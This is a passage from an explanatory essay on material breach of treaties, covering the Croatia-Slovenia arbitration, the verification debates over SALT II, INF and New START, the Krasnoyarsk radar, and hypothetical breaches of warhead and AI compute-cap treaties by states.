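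Croatia did not return to the arbitration after the ruling. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration no matter what* (2017) reports that Slovenia's foreign minister warned that tourists would have difficulty crossing Slovenia to reach Croatia if Croatia ignored the tribunal's award. Croatia rejected the final award, issued in June 2017. Slovenia sued in the EU's Court of Justice, which decided in 2020 that it had no jurisdiction.

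### Criticism of the ruling

The Croatian Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs' *Press release on the Arbitral Tribunal's decision* called the decision a missed opportunity to restore confidence in the tribunal. Criticism from the losing side is to be expected, but some academic criticism is harder to dismiss.

Runjić (2019), in *Consequences of the Ex Parte Communications in the Arbitration*, accepts that a material breach must defeat an object or purpose of the treaty and argues that this breach did. Besides a settlement, the two states wanted a fair and just result, reached under international law and in a spirit of good neighbourliness, and in his view the secret calls defeated that aim. His argument fits the commission's remark about "any object or purpose" quite well. The tribunal answered that a recomposed panel could still be fair. Whether that is enough depends partly on whether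 fairness means only an impartial decision or also a process that the losing side can trust.

Xiouri (2019), in *Material breach of a treaty*, sees the ruling as favouring the stability of treaties through a strict reading that departs somewhat from the letter of Article 60(3). The article requires the breached provision to be essential to achieving the treaty's purpose, whereas the tribunal required the breach to defeat that purpose. A rule against secret contacts with arbitrators is surely essential to a fair arbitration, so on a literal reading Croatia could claim a material breach as soon as Drenik and Sekolec discussed the deliberations. The Namibia opinion does not justify the tribunal's stricter test, because the court there described a breach that destroyed a treaty's purpose without holding that only such a breach is material.

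Another difficulty is that the tribunal gave weight to repairs that nobody had made when Croatia decided to end the agreement. Croatia ended it eight days after the newspapers published the recordings. The tribunal did not have its replacement members until September, released Sekolec's documents in December and ruled the following June. The convention normally requires a state to give three months' notice before ending a treaty, which gives the violator some time to put things right, but the injured state may still have to guess whether it will.

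The ruling binds only Croatia and Slovenia, and an arbitration agreement is an unusual treaty because the tribunal could repair the damage itself and see whether the repairs had worked. The tribunal also applied its strict test to termination. Article 60 sets the same threshold for suspension, but a state that had only suspended part of a treaty could argue that it should face a less demanding test, and no later court has settled the point.

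### One warhead over the limit, then 500

The warhead treaty shows how much these readings differ. Suppose C has 1,001 warheads, one over the limit, because a clerk at a submarine base miscounted. If only the importance of the provision matters, this is a material breach, and D can claim a right to end the treaty and then build as many warheads as it likes. That would damage the treaty's purpose far more than C's extra warhead. If the violation must be significant, an excess of 0.1% is almost certainly not a material breach, and it plainly does not defeat the purpose of preventing a successful first strike.

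Now suppose C has 1,500 warheads, 50% over the limit. The breach would be material under both the literal reading and the American Restatement. Under the tribunal's test, the result may depend on what C does next. If C refuses to remove the extra warheads, D has a strong case that the treaty can no longer achieve its aim. If C admits the violation and dismantles all 500 within a few months while D's inspectors watch, the treaty can perhaps still achieve its aim, and D may have no right to terminate.

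| What C has done | Importance of the provision decides | Violation must also be significant | Breach must defeat the treaty's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 warheads through a counting error | Material | Not material | Not material |
| 1,500 warheads, and C keeps them | Material | Material | Probably material |
| 1,500 warheads, but C removes the excess under inspection | Material | Material | Probably not material |
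| 1,000 warheads, but C bars inspectors for good | Material | Material | Probably material |

The third row is the hardest case for the tribunal's approach. Under it, C could build 500 extra warheads in secret, keep them until D finds out, and then save the treaty by giving them up. D would reply that it can no longer believe C's declarations, which is close to Fitzmaurice's idea of a breach that leaves no reason for confidence. The border arbitration could continue because new arbitrators replaced the ones who had resigned, whereas D would still be dealing with C.

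Loss of trust could also matter in the case of a single extra warhead. If D's inspectors found it behind a false wall, the number would still be 1,001, but a counting error would no longer explain it. None of the three readings takes much account of the concealment. The literal reading already treats the breach as material, and the tribunal's test depends on whether the treaty still works. D's best argument would probably be that C has violated the duty to declare its warheads, and that C would not have built a false wall to hide only one.

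If D can choose when to act, it should ask C to remove the excess before declaring a material breach. A refusal would strengthen D's case under the strictest of these readings. If C agrees, D may lose its ground for ending the treaty, but C will have 500 fewer warheads.

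## Judging whether the violation is militarily significant

If C hides 500 extra warheads and later removes them under inspection, D may have no right to end the treaty. D's government would still want to know how much danger it had been in, and whether it could have found out about the warheads in time to respond. The American test of military significance addresses those two questions.

### From "adequate" to "effective" verification

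The test took shape in the debate over SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear missiles and bombers that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979. Washington would have to check compliance mainly with satellites and listening posts. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1978) printed a paper on verification that it had received from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) before the negotiations ended. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative critic, describes an official report in which the Carter administration conceded that some cheating might go undetected. The administration was nevertheless confident that the United States would discover, in time to respond, any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance.

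Officials called this "adequate" verification. Defense Secretary Harold Brown had to defend it after the United States lost two listening posts in the Iranian revolution. In April 1979 The New York Times reported his estimate that the United States would need about a year to regain adequate verification of the treaty. Brown thought the gap was tolerable because the Soviet Union would need a "period of years" to complete work that might violate the treaty. In testimony that July, he defined adequate verification as the ability to identify cheating large enough to pose a significant risk, in time to respond sufficiently.

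The Senate Intelligence Committee found that monitoring could be even harder without SALT II, because the Soviet Union would be free to conceal more, according to a White House statement in the archive of the American Presidency Project (1979). The Senate never voted on the treaty, which Carter set aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, had been one of SALT II's most prominent opponents. By 1988 he was advising Ronald Reagan and asking the Senate to approve the INF Treaty, which required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Hafemeister quotes Nitze's standard for what Nitze called effective verification. If the other side exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should detect it early enough to respond and "deny the other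 side the benefit of the violation".

Carter's "adequate" verification and Reagan's "effective" verification have similar definitions, although Reagan's officials presented theirs as stricter. Nitze's definition of "effective" does require more of the response, which must cancel the cheater's gain. The treaties themselves differed more, since the INF Treaty let inspectors visit missile sites and SALT II did not.

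Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition in 1992, when the Senate was considering the START treaty on long-range weapons, and added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. His addition covers a state that cheats a little at a time, which Nitze's wording might miss.

### A missile limit in numbers

To apply Nitze's definition, officials need to know how large an advantage would matter, how soon they would notice the cheating, and how long they would need to respond. They then compare the detection and response times with the time the cheater needs to build up that advantage.

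Suppose C and D sign a second treaty that limits each of them to 300 missiles with one nuclear warhead apiece. D keeps all its missiles in underground silos, and C has to aim two missiles at a silo to be sure of destroying it. If C fired all 300 missiles, it would destroy 150 silos and leave D with 150 missiles. D's generals think they need 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. C could therefore exceed the limit by up to 100 missiles without leaving D with fewer than 100.

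C's hidden factory makes four missiles a month, so C needs 25 months to make 100. D expects its satellites and inspectors to find the factory within 12 months. D then plans to suspend the limit and build its own missiles, also at four a month, but it needs ten months to restart production. D therefore starts building in month 22, when C has 88 extra missiles and an attack would still leave D with 106. After that, the number of D's missiles that would survive an attack rises, because C has to build two missiles to offset each new one of D's.

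Verification is effective in this case because the 12 months to detect and the 10 to respond add up to less than the 25 that C needs. More generally:

time to detect + time to respond ≤ extra missiles that matter ÷ missiles built per month

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result.

| C's hidden output | D finds the factory after | D starts building in | C's extra missiles by then | D's missiles left after an attack |
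|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a month | 12 months | Month 22 | 88 | 106 |
| 4 a month | 18 months | Month 28 | 112 | 94 |
| 8 a month | 12 months | Month 22 | 176 | 62 |

If D takes 18 months to find the factory, it spends about six months below its minimum. If C builds eight missiles a month, D never recovers, because its own four a month only stop the shortfall from growing. D could improve its position without better intelligence by keeping a production line ready. If it needed only four months to respond, it could take as long as 21 months to find a factory making four missiles a month without falling below its minimum.

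The answer also depends on how cautious D's generals are. If they wanted 140 missiles to survive an attack, 20 extra missiles would be significant, and C could build them in five months. D would then have to call the same treaty unverifiable, even though C's factory and D's satellites had not changed.

### How officials measured real treaties

C could also have kept missiles it already owned when the treaty took effect, so it would not have needed time to build them. Senators worried about this in 1988. Nitze told them that no inspection system could guarantee that the Soviet Union had not hidden some missiles, according to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of his testimony. But the treaty also banned flight tests, so Soviet commanders would become less and less confident that hidden missiles worked. The former CIA director William Colby agreed that Moscow could hide "a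 single weapon, or several weapons", but not "an effective military force", the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. Neither account specifies how many weapons would make an effective force.

In the 1994 debate over the Chemical Weapons Convention, General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that even one metric ton of chemical agent could have a military effect in some limited circumstances. The convention bans chemical weapons entirely, so any hidden stock is a violation, but it lets each party keep up to one ton of the most dangerous agents for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. The CIA director, James Woolsey, said he could not claim high confidence in detecting violations, especially small ones.

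Together, the two statements suggested that the convention failed the test. Opponents led by Senator Jesse Helms made that argument in 1997 and proposed a condition that would have delayed ratification until the president certified that the United States could detect militarily significant violations with high confidence. Supporters answered that a stock large enough to matter against American troops, who had protective suits, would be much bigger than a ton. They added that an army would also have to store it, load it into weapons and train soldiers to use it, all of which inspectors or spies might notice. The Senate removed the condition and approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

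A ton of nerve agent would do far more harm to a city than to a prepared army. Shalikashvili's figure was reasonable for an unprotected target, and his critics and supporters disagreed partly about whom the treaty was meant to protect.

The Pentagon took another approach to New START, the 2010 treaty that capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told the Senate that he and the Joint Chiefs did not believe Russia could cheat in a militarily significant way, partly because of inspections and partly because of the strength of the American force. They judged that even large-scale cheating would not affect the ability of American submarines and bombers to strike back.

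In the missile example, this is like giving D another 100 missiles on submarines that C cannot find. However many extra missiles C builds, D will still have those 100, so no violation of the limit can be significant by the generals' measure. That is reassuring for D, but it means the test cannot help D decide which violations deserve a response.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

American officials argued most about a violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. The idea was that neither would start a nuclear war if it could not block the retaliation. Each could build large early-warning radars only along its borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could also guide interceptors towards incoming warheads, a job known as battle management. The Los Angeles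 Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* (1988) gives a second reason for the rule. Radars take longer to build than any other part of a missile defence, so an illegal one could be the first sign that the rest was coming.

In 1983 the United States spotted such a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in two ten-storey buildings. It stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border and looked out over 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. Reagan declared it a violation in 1984, and the House of Representatives agreed by 416 votes to none in 1987, as Reagan noted in a message on Soviet compliance. Later that year Mikhail Gorbachev halted construction, and a congressional delegation filmed the empty interiors.

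It was much less clear whether the radar was dangerous. Twenty senators wrote to Reagan in 1988 urging him to declare a material breach. They argued that the radar would have about ten times the power of each of the 12 radars that the United States had planned in 1969 for its own nationwide defence. Its inland site also gave at least six minutes less warning, which suggested to them that it was meant for battle management.

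The CIA director, William Webster, instead attributed the radar to a gap in the Soviet warning network, and thought planners had probably put it inland because the border region was wasteland. American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the radar could manage a battle. Webster estimated that the Soviet Union would need three to four years to repair it.

Reagan's advisers met that July to decide whether to declare a material breach. His national security adviser, Colin Powell, sent a briefing paper on the legal test in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Powell's staff quoted Article 60(3), the International Law Commission's view that a breach must be serious, and the American Law Institute's requirement that it be "significant". Every agency agreed that the rule on radars was essential to the treaty, because radars took years to build, which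 gave the other side warning. Most thought the Soviet Union had already used up some of that warning time, which was enough for a material breach.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department disagreed. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, General Robert Herres, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, argued that "from a military point of view" the building was "simply not a material breach", and that there could be none until the radar was switched on. Even then, he said, the United States would have time to respond while the Soviet Union calibrated it. He added that one radar made little difference and that Moscow could build a nationwide defence without it.

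Herres applied the test of military significance to a legal question. On a literal reading of Article 60(3), it does not matter whether the radar worked, because the Soviet Union had violated an essential provision by building it where it did. His argument would be stronger under the stricter test that the arbitrators later applied to Croatia and Slovenia, since an empty building had not defeated the treaty's purpose. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, also thought the breach was not material while the radar was not operating. Attorney General Edwin Meese replied that a burglar who climbs in through a window and then climbs out has still committed a crime.

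Much of the meeting was about consequences. Max Kampelman, an arms negotiator, warned that "material breach" were "magic words that signal an intent to withdraw". John Whitehead of the State Department thought the Soviet Union was better placed to build a defence quickly if the treaty collapsed. Nitze expected Moscow to use the Vienna Convention's dispute procedures to delay any response for years. Only the science adviser, William Graham, spoke openly against the treaty.

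The advocates of declaring a material breach had no response ready. Powell's paper explained that the United States could already do anything the treaty allowed, and needed the declaration only if it wanted to suspend part of the treaty. No agency had proposed a suspension. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci wanted to declare the breach before studying the options, arguing that if Reagan would not act on such a clear case, no later president would.

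Reagan compromised, and on 8 August the White House called the radar "a significant violation of a central element" of the treaty, according to the text held by the Reagan Library (1988). It said the United States would have to consider declaring a material breach, and told the Pentagon to prepare proportionate responses. At a review conference in Geneva that month, Soviet negotiators refused to dismantle the radar without American concessions. The United States replied that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar was gone. On 18 January 1989, two days before he left office, Reagan wrote in his diary that his administration regarded the radar as a serious breach and did not have time "to change that to a 'Material Breach'", as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records.

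Nine months later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his parliament that the radar, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He implied that the Soviet military had misled the civilian leadership about the radar's purpose, and said it had taken years to learn the whole truth. The Soviet Union had already promised to demolish the station, and the work ended in 1992.

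The United States probably caught the radar in time to pass Nitze's test. When Reagan's advisers met five years after its discovery, it was still at least three years from working. But construction had begun around 1979, so the United States took about four years to notice a building of that size. A smaller violation might have stayed hidden for much longer.

The United States could lawfully apply pressure by refusing to sign a new treaty, since it had no duty to sign one, and Shevardnadze said removing the radar would open the way to an agreement. Former senator Richard Lugar later cited the case as proof that patient diplomacy works, in the House Armed Services Committee's *INF Withdrawal and the Future of Arms Control* (2019). Alexander Vershbow, a former American ambassador, drew a more mixed lesson at the same hearing. Gorbachev had overruled his military, and Vershbow thought Russia's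 present leaders probably saw this as a weakness to avoid.

### A report that left out military significance

When the Senate approved START, it requested a compliance report that would weigh the military significance of Soviet violations against that of Soviet compliance. Hafemeister, who had worked on the Senate committee behind the request, found that the March 1993 report barely made this comparison. It had 11 pages on violations, just over two on compliance and just over one comparing them, and its title no longer included the phrase "military significance".

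The entire comparison for the INF Treaty was one sentence, which concluded that the treaty had strengthened Western security. Hafemeister judged that none of the six listed violations was militarily significant. Soviet crews had moved missiles on their launchers when the two should have been separated, and inspectors found two missiles at a base that should already have sent them for destruction. For ten days in 1990, officials at one factory refused to let American inspectors X-ray outgoing missiles.

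The Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles that could carry 3,154 warheads, more than three times the 856 warheads the United States gave up. The 72 undeclared SS-23 missiles that Moscow had transferred to its allies were more serious, but they amounted to about 4% of the number destroyed.

Hafemeister favored arms control, and his list does not settle whether the violations deserved a stronger protest. But his criticism of the report seems fair. The report's writers had the figures for a comparison and left them out, so Congress learned much more about the Soviet violations than about their military significance.

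### For and against the test

Defenders of the test think governments should judge a treaty by whether it makes them safer. *SALT II*, a 1979 seminar paper, argues that the purpose of verification is to secure the treaty's benefits, "not to win technical, legal points". If the United States had left the INF Treaty over two missiles at the wrong base, the Soviet Union could have kept hundreds more. Requiring perfect detection would also rule out almost any treaty, because some weapons are small enough to hide in a shed.

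Reagan rejected part of this reasoning. He insisted on "strict compliance with all provisions" while his own officials were asking senators to accept that some violations might go undetected. The positions are compatible if the test determines only which treaties to sign, and the United States protests every violation it finds. They conflict if officials also use the test to decide whether to respond to a violation at all.

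A government that has told its senators that only significant violations matter has a motive to find each new violation insignificant. Critics say that governments often did so. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* attacked the assumption that violations were "irrelevant" because a cheater could gain little from them. In *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, Senator Gordon Humphrey accused both the Nixon and Carter administrations of misleading Congress about Soviet compliance.

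The test can also miss a violation that builds up gradually. C could exceed its limit of 300 missiles by ten more each year, and D might reasonably judge each batch too small to matter. After ten years C would have the 100 extra missiles that D's generals fear. Baker's phrase "patterns of marginal violations" addresses this, but only if D keeps a running total and decides in advance what total would make it act.

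Paula DeSutter, a former State Department official responsible for verification, told the 2019 hearing that ignoring repeated violations of one treaty weakens every other limit the United States has set. She judged small violations by how the state responds when someone raises the problem. If it corrects the problem, the violation may have been a mistake, but if it refuses, it is probably cheating deliberately. The Soviet Union changed its practice on moving missiles after American complaints, but it kept the Krasnoyarsk radar standing for six years.

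Another weakness of the formula for effective verification is that it counts only the time needed to respond and assumes the will to respond. The strategist Fred Iklé warned in 1961 that democracies might detect cheating and still struggle to act on it. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* argued that the United States had failed to react effectively ever since. The Krasnoyarsk case partly supports this, because the administration spent years calling the radar a violation without settling on a military response. But the Soviet Union gave up the radar anyway, so a nonmilitary response could also work.

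The accusing state also decides how large a violation must be to count as militarily significant. D's generals could lower the threshold from 100 missiles to 20 by changing how many of their own missiles they wanted to survive. Reagan administration officials could not agree among themselves about the radar, and C would have even less reason to accept D's figure. New START shows that the threshold can also be raised. DeSutter told the committee that the treaty was not effectively verifiable and that its rules for counting weapons gave Russia limitless room to expand its force legally. The Pentagon reached a more reassuring answer largely because it asked whether American submarines and bombers would survive.

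The test is most useful for deciding how urgently to act. If C is a few months from an advantage that D cannot offset, D may have to start building at once, but if C is two years away, D has time to negotiate. D should object to the violation in either case, because C would learn from D's silence how much it can get away with.

### When the two tests disagree

The table sorts some of these violations by both tests.

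| | Militarily significant | Not militarily significant |
|---|---|---|
| **Material breach** | C builds 500 extra warheads in secret and refuses to remove them | The Krasnoyarsk radar, in the view of most of Reagan's advisers |
| **Not a material breach** | C builds the same 500 warheads but removes them under inspection, if a breach must defeat the treaty's purpose | Soviet crews move training launchers without notice under the INF Treaty |

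Russia's 9M729 missile may be a similar case to the radar. Vershbow called it a material breach of the INF Treaty, but in *After Deployment*, Wolfsthal (2017) doubted that a limited deployment was strategically significant.

The bottom-left box is the strangest, and in arms control it depends on the strict test from the Croatian case. A violation is more likely to fall in that box when the treaty has nothing to do with weapons. Suppose C and D have agreed to study the ocean together, and each must publish the routes of its research ships. C leaves out one voyage, during which its ship finds the patrol area of D's missile submarines. The omission breaks a minor reporting rule and hardly affects the research, so D probably has no right to end the agreement, but no treaty prevents it from moving its submarines.

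## Suspending, terminating or leaving the treaty

If C refuses to remove its 500 extra warheads, D may invoke C's material breach under Article 60(1) of the Vienna Convention as a ground for terminating the warhead treaty or suspending all or part of it. D needs no other state's agreement, because the treaty has only two parties. State B cannot terminate its compute treaty alone, because that treaty has ten other parties besides A and B.

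The International Law Commission explained in its 1966 commentary that the words "invoke as a ground" do not entitle the injured state simply to declare the treaty over. If C denies the breach, or denies that it is material, the two states have a dispute that they must try to settle peacefully. The commission justified the right to invoke a breach as a matter of fairness, because a state should not have to keep its side of a treaty when the other does not. D also keeps any claim to compensation for harm caused by C's breach.

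### Who may act when there are many parties

Article 60(2) provides for three responses to a material breach of a treaty with more than two parties.

| Who acts | What they may do | Towards whom |
|---|---|---|
| All the parties except the violator, unanimously | Terminate the treaty, or suspend all or part of it | The violator alone, or everyone |
| A party that the breach specially affects | Suspend all or part of the treaty | The violator alone |
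| Any party except the violator, if one breach radically changes every party's position | Suspend all or part of the treaty | All the other parties |

All eleven other parties to the compute treaty would have to agree before they could expel State A or end the treaty, so a single ally of State A could block either step. *Material Breach and its Exception* (Chatinakrob, 2018) reports that Simma and Tams believe this agreement can be informal. If the other parties expelled State A, they could keep the cap among themselves and owe State A nothing under it.

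A state acting alone can only suspend the treaty. The commission thought that suspension would normally protect that state well enough, and that the other parties also had an interest in the treaty. Suppose twelve states promise to open their ports to one another's ships, and one shuts out the ships of a single neighbour. The breach specially affects that neighbour, which can close its own ports to the violator and still admit the other parties' ships.

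A compute cap cannot be divided this way. If State B trains an oversized system, it breaks its promise to all eleven other parties, even if it intends the system as a response to State A. Governments commenting on the commission's draft had raised this problem, and the commission used disarmament treaties as its example. A party to such a treaty cannot stop performing towards the violator without violating its obligations to everyone else. But if it keeps performing, it may have no protection against "the threat resulting from the arming of the defaulting State". The commission therefore proposed the rule in Article 60(2)(c), which lets any party suspend the treaty towards all the others without their prior agreement.

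The rule covers treaties "of such a character" that one party's material breach radically changes every party's position. State B would have to show that the breach was material and that the treaty was of this kind. Under the rule's wording, it would not also have to show that this particular breach had changed every party's position. A treaty capping training compute would probably qualify, because each party limits its compute on the understanding that the others do too.

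The other ten parties have the same right. If State B suspends the cap and starts training larger systems, the others have more reason to do the same, and the treaty could collapse without anyone voting to end it. Fitzmaurice called treaties of this kind interdependent and would have let the other parties terminate them, according to Chatinakrob. Suspension at least allows the treaty to resume if State A complies. State B could also limit the damage by suspending only its own cap and continuing to declare its chips, so that the other ten could still see how much capacity it had.

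### Notice, objections and delay

To guard against pretexts, the commission attached a procedure to the right. Under Articles 65 and 67, State B must notify all the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why. It must then wait at least three months after they receive the notice, "except in cases of special urgency". If nobody objects, it can carry out the measure by sending the other parties a formal document. Unless the head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs the document, the other parties may ask for proof of the signatory's authority.

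The commission noticed that leaders sometimes denounced treaties in public speeches at moments of tension. It insisted that a speech could not replace the formal act.

Any party can object, and State A almost certainly would. State B and the objecting parties must then seek a solution by the peaceful means listed in Article 33 of the UN Charter, which include negotiation, mediation and arbitration. If they have not found one within 12 months, Article 66 allows any of them to start conciliation through the UN secretary-general. The conciliators can propose a settlement but cannot impose it. Under the same article, a party can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice without the others' consent only if it concerns a conflict with one of the few rules of international law that no treaty may override.

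Nitze feared this kind of delay in the Krasnoyarsk case. State A could object on the day it received the notice, and its 4,000 chips could then repeat their 20-day run 18 times in the 12 months before conciliation could begin.

Article 65 suggests that State B must observe the cap all that time, because it allows State B to go ahead if nobody objects and requires it to seek a solution if somebody does. The commission's principle of fairness suggests the opposite, because State B would be keeping its promise while State A broke the same one. The commission considered compulsory judgment by the court but found too little support among governments, and it left open what should happen in a deadlock. If talks failed, each government would have to "appreciate the situation and to act as good faith demands".

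State B can partly avoid the delay in two ways. It can claim special urgency, which the convention does not define. As worded, urgency shortens the three-month wait but does not remove the duty to notify the other parties or seek a settlement. Under Article 65(5), State B can also invoke State A's breach without having given notice, if it does so in reply to State A demanding performance or accusing it of a violation.

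These details may matter less for the United States, which is not a party to the convention. In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, the International Court of Justice found Hungary's termination premature and said that Articles 65 to 67 at least generally reflect customary law and rest partly on a duty to act in good faith. Chatinakrob concludes that Article 65 is customary law. The court's more cautious wording supports a duty to give reasonable notice and to negotiate, but it does not clearly make the three-month minimum binding on states outside the convention.

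Under Article 68, State B may revoke its notice at any time before the notice takes effect. Some governments had objected that the other parties need the notice period to prepare for the end of the treaty, but the commission thought it more important to encourage states to reconsider.

### Keeping the right to respond

State B may want to say nothing about the hidden data centre for a while, perhaps to protect its informant. Under Article 45, a state loses the right to invoke a breach if, once aware of the facts, it expressly agrees that the treaty remains in force or acts in a way that amounts to accepting this. The commission wanted to stop a state from carrying on "as if nothing had happened" and raising the breach much later, when it wished to leave for other reasons.

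The article sets no time limit, and the commission expected each case to be decided according to good faith. Suspicion probably does not count as awareness of the facts, so State B can keep investigating without weakening its position. But once it has the engineer's logs, each routine exchange of data with State A slightly weakens that position. State B can protect itself by protesting in writing and reserving its rights, without revealing where the logs came from.

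State B can also choose how much of the treaty to suspend. Article 44 generally requires a state to suspend or leave a treaty as a whole, because the parties agreed to it as a package. If a ground such as an error affects only certain clauses, a state may drop those clauses alone if they are separable from the rest, were not an essential basis of the other parties' consent, and continuing with the rest would not be unjust. For breach, however, Article 60 lets the injured state suspend a treaty "in whole or in part" and does not repeat those conditions. A state that uses a treaty's own withdrawal clause must leave the whole treaty unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

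### Leaving without proving a breach

Many arms control treaties have a withdrawal clause that does not mention breach. Under Article XV of the INF Treaty, a party could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". It had to give six months' notice and explain what the events were. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the treaty did not limit what could count as an extraordinary event and gave the other side no way to contest the claim. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal under a treaty's own terms, so such a withdrawal is lawful whether or not anyone has breached the treaty.

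With such a clause, State B would not have to prove that the oversized run took place, show its satellite images or risk exposing its informant. State A could not delay State B's departure by objecting. If State B was mistaken and the chips had been serving customers, its departure would still have been lawful, unlike a suspension for breach. State B could also leave over something that broke no promise, such as a huge training programme in a country outside the treaty.

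Withdrawal also has drawbacks. State B would have to observe the cap throughout the notice period, unless it also had grounds to suspend. After withdrawing, it would lose its right to inspect State A's data centres. State A would no longer owe it anything under the treaty, although State A would still be bound to the other ten parties to observe the cap.

Under Article 56, a party to a treaty with no withdrawal clause may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The party must give at least 12 months' notice.

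A right to withdraw from a treaty does not obviously include a right to suspend it. Russia said in April 2007 that it would suspend the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, which limited tanks, artillery and combat aircraft. It objected to American plans to put missile defences in Europe, according to Opinio Juris' *Russia “Suspends” Participation in Conventional Forces Treaty* (2007), and those plans broke no limit in the treaty. The treaty allowed withdrawal under a "supreme interests" clause, and Russia could argue that suspending did less harm than leaving. But a state that leaves gives up its rights along with its duties, while a state that suspends may try to keep its seat. Article 42 of the Vienna Convention allows suspension only on grounds found in the treaty or the convention itself.

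Ukraine faced a similar difficulty when it suspended the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 2025. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* explains that the treaty does not allow suspension during an armed conflict, so Ukraine would need a ground in the general law of treaties. Material breach is one such ground, but Russia could not have breached the treaty because it had never joined.

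### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The United States used suspension and withdrawal together to end the INF Treaty in 2019, in a dispute over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* cites an account by Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, that Russia probably began developing the missile by the mid-2000s and had finished testing it by 2015.

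Coats described how the tests disguised the missile. The INF Treaty banned only ground-launched missiles, and it let each side test sea-launched and air-launched ones from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a missile that could travel a banned distance from a mobile launcher on land.

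American officials raised the matter with Moscow in May 2013. In July 2014 the State Department reported that Russia was "in violation" of its duty not to possess, produce or flight-test such a missile, and Barack Obama wrote to Vladimir Putin about it. The department did not use the term "material breach". Opinio Juris' *Is Violating “Serious Obligations” of the INF Treaty the same as its “Material Breach”?* (2014) treats this omission as significant, because a treaty lawyer would expect the term from a government that meant to use the remedies in Article 60. At that point the United States was only protesting and asking Russia to comply.

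The United States repeated its finding that Russia had violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty every year until 2018. The Congressional Research Service reports that by then the United States had given Russia the names of companies that built the disputed missile and the coordinates of the tests. Russia denied any violation and complained that it had seen no proof. The two sides met in the treaty's Special Verification Commission in November 2016 and December 2017 but did not settle the dispute.

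Meanwhile, Russia had begun to deploy the missile. In March 2017 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that Russia had done so deliberately to threaten NATO facilities. But Jim Mattis, the incoming defence secretary, had written earlier that year that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". He was more worried about the risk to allies and damage to other arms control agreements. By October 2018 he was calling the situation "untenable" and saying that Russia must comply or the United States would have to match its capabilities.

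Producing the missile violated an essential provision, whatever its military significance, because the whole point of the treaty was to ban such missiles. Congress went further in its 2019 defence authorisation act, which said that Russia had "defeated the object and purpose" of the treaty and that the United States was entitled to suspend it. That wording would satisfy even the strict test from the Croatian arbitration. However, Congress was only giving an opinion, and the act left the formal decision to the president.

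The administration's first measures did not depend on a material breach. In December 2017 it announced research into an American missile of the same range as the Russian one, and economic measures against organisations involved in making the Russian missile. The treaty banned production and flight tests, and officials said the research would stay within its terms. They promised to end the research and the economic measures if Russia complied.

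### Sixty days, then six months

At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in September 2018, its chairman, Bob Corker, said that some people wanted to leave the treaty and others thought this was exactly what Putin hoped for. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the senators that "our patience is not unlimited" (*Status of U.S.-Russia Arms Control Efforts*, 2020).

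On 20 October Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. He blamed Russia's violation and China, which had never been a party. The announcement had no legal effect because Article XV required formal notice to the other parties, which he had not given.

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach at NATO headquarters on 4 December and said that the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to compliance. NATO's foreign ministers collectively declared for the first time that the 9M729 violated the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. INF Treaty Termination Strategy Falls Short* (2018). European governments had asked for the 60-day delay, and Pompeo promised that the United States would not test, produce or deploy banned missiles during it.

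This declaration rested on the rule in Article 60, which the United States accepts as customary law. It fitted the procedure less well, because the 60 days' notice was about a month short of the usual three months. Washington could hardly claim special urgency after five years of complaints, especially when its own defence secretary had doubted that the missile gave Russia a significant advantage. The United States would reply that the three-month period did not bind a state that was not party to the convention, and that Russia had received far more than three months' warning.

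Those complaints also protected the United States under Article 45. According to The Moscow Times (2018), Pompeo said that American officials had raised the missile at least 30 times since 2013. Russia could have pointed to the Special Verification Commission's meeting of December 2017, where both sides agreed to work to preserve the treaty. Read literally, that statement comes close to agreeing that the treaty remains in force. But the United States was demanding the missile's destruction at the time, and under a rule based on good faith, a government should not lose the right to suspend a treaty because it first tried to save it.

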